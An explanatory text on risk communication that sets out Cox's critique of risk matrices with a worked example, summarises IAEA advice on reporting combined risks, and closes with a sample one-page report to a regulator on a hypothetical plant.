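A risk matrix turns numbers into coloured boxes. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the colours can rank hazards in the wrong order.

A risk matrix could have four boxes, divided at a yearly chance of 50 per cent and a loss of $50 million. A hazard below both lines would be "low", one above both would be "high", and any other would be "medium".

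| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| B | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

The hazard with the lowest rating has more than twice the expected loss of the other two, but a manager who worked through the list by colour would deal with it last.

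Adding more boxes to the matrix reduces the error but can't remove it. Suppose likelihood runs up the side, severity runs along the bottom, and two neighbouring boxes in a row have different ratings. A hazard in the top right corner of the lower-rated box is almost as severe as one in the bottom left corner of the higher-rated box, and it is more likely, so it has the greater expected loss despite its lower rating. This happens in any matrix because lines of equal expected loss are curved and the straight sides of the boxes can't follow them.

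Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He called a matrix "worse than useless" when the likelier hazards are also the less harmful ones, as in the table. Catastrophic hazards often follow that pattern. Officials may care about more than expected loss and want to rank C above B because its loss is larger. That would not justify the matrix's ranking of A above B, because A has the smallest loss of the three.

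A poorly known hazard also has no single place on the matrix. If each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, the third hazard's 90 per cent range fills four bands. Its median of 1 in a million and its mean of 50 in a million fall in different bands, so someone has to choose which to use. On the UK's national matrix, both fall in the bottom band, which includes everything below about 400 in a million per year, so no choice is needed. An official can represent the uncertainty better by drawing the hazard as a bar across several boxes, but the hazard then has no single colour to rank it by.

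### What the IAEA advises

The IAEA bases its advice about reporting combined risks on what its member states do, not on experiments. The advice starts with who will read the report and what they have to decide.

A plant's managers should see the mean total next to any limit, a breakdown by hazard, and how uncertain each part is. They also need to know which parts are pessimistic and which improvements are worth considering. The IAEA thinks detailed probability curves are of limited use to them. Its example chart has a bar for the total and one for each hazard, marks the uncertainty in each, and includes notes on how far to trust the results. The IAEA also warns that showing only part of the risk can mislead unless the report acknowledges what else might contribute.

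Staff mostly don't need the numbers. A poster can list the most important systems and the rooms where nobody should store anything flammable. For operators, the IAEA suggests listing each critical action and its reason, such as switching off unneeded equipment early in a blackout to make the batteries last longer.

A total close to the limit is difficult to report to a regulator. The IAEA draws the limit as a broad shaded band, so that a mean slightly below it doesn't look like a clear pass. A second chart shows how the total changes when analysts vary an assumption. The operator should also explain in words what the uncertainty implies, including how much confidence it has in its model. This approach suits the example plant well, because its total of 100.3 is too close to the limit of 100 for anyone to measure the difference.

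The IAEA gives much less guidance on communicating with the public. It recommends plain language and a focus on qualitative points, and says that comparisons with familiar risks may sometimes help. Both the qualitative focus and the comparisons need care. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague wording reduced trust the most, and a comparison with road accidents, for example, can give the impression that engineers know the two risks equally well.

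### A one-page report on the example plant

The report below is for the regulator. It assumes the specialists gave the third hazard a median of 1 in a million per year and an error factor of 100, and it uses the costs from the earlier budget example.

*Frequency of severe accidents at the plant*

The plant meets its limit if we count only the hazards that engineers know well. With the third hazard included, the mean total is almost exactly at the limit, and we can't say with confidence whether the plant meets it.

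All figures are accidents per million years. The limit is 100.

| Hazard | Mean | 90 per cent range | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures | 20 | Treated as exact | Strong |
| Fires | 30 | Treated as exact | Medium |
| Total without the third hazard | 50 | Treated as exact | |
| Third hazard | 50.3 | 0.01 to 100 | Weak |
| Total with the third hazard | 100.3 | 50 to 150 | |

The specialists' best guess for the third hazard is 1, far below its mean. They are about 92 per cent confident that the true total is under the limit. The mean is so high because they can't exclude a small chance that the hazard is hundreds of times more frequent than they think. No accident record or test supports that part of the estimate. The figure covers only the hazard acting alone, and nobody has studied whether it could start a fire or disable the sprinklers.

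These findings or measures would change the result:

| Change | Mean total | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists can rule out more than 1,000 per million years for the third hazard | 69 | Meets it |
| Specialists narrow the error factor from 100 to 30 | 58 | Meets it |
| Specialists widen the error factor from 100 to 300 | 460 | Exceeds it |
| The operator spends $5 million on fire protection | 85 | Meets it |
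| The operator spends $5 million on the third hazard | 75 | Meets it |

We recommend first asking the specialists whether they can rule out a frequency above 1,000 per million years, and on what evidence. About 4,000 years of combined operation without such an accident, at plants that share the hazard, would be a good reason to rule it out. If they can't, the operator should pay for one of the two measures before the regulator approves the plant. Spending on the third hazard gives the larger estimated reduction, but we can be surer of the reduction from spending on fires.
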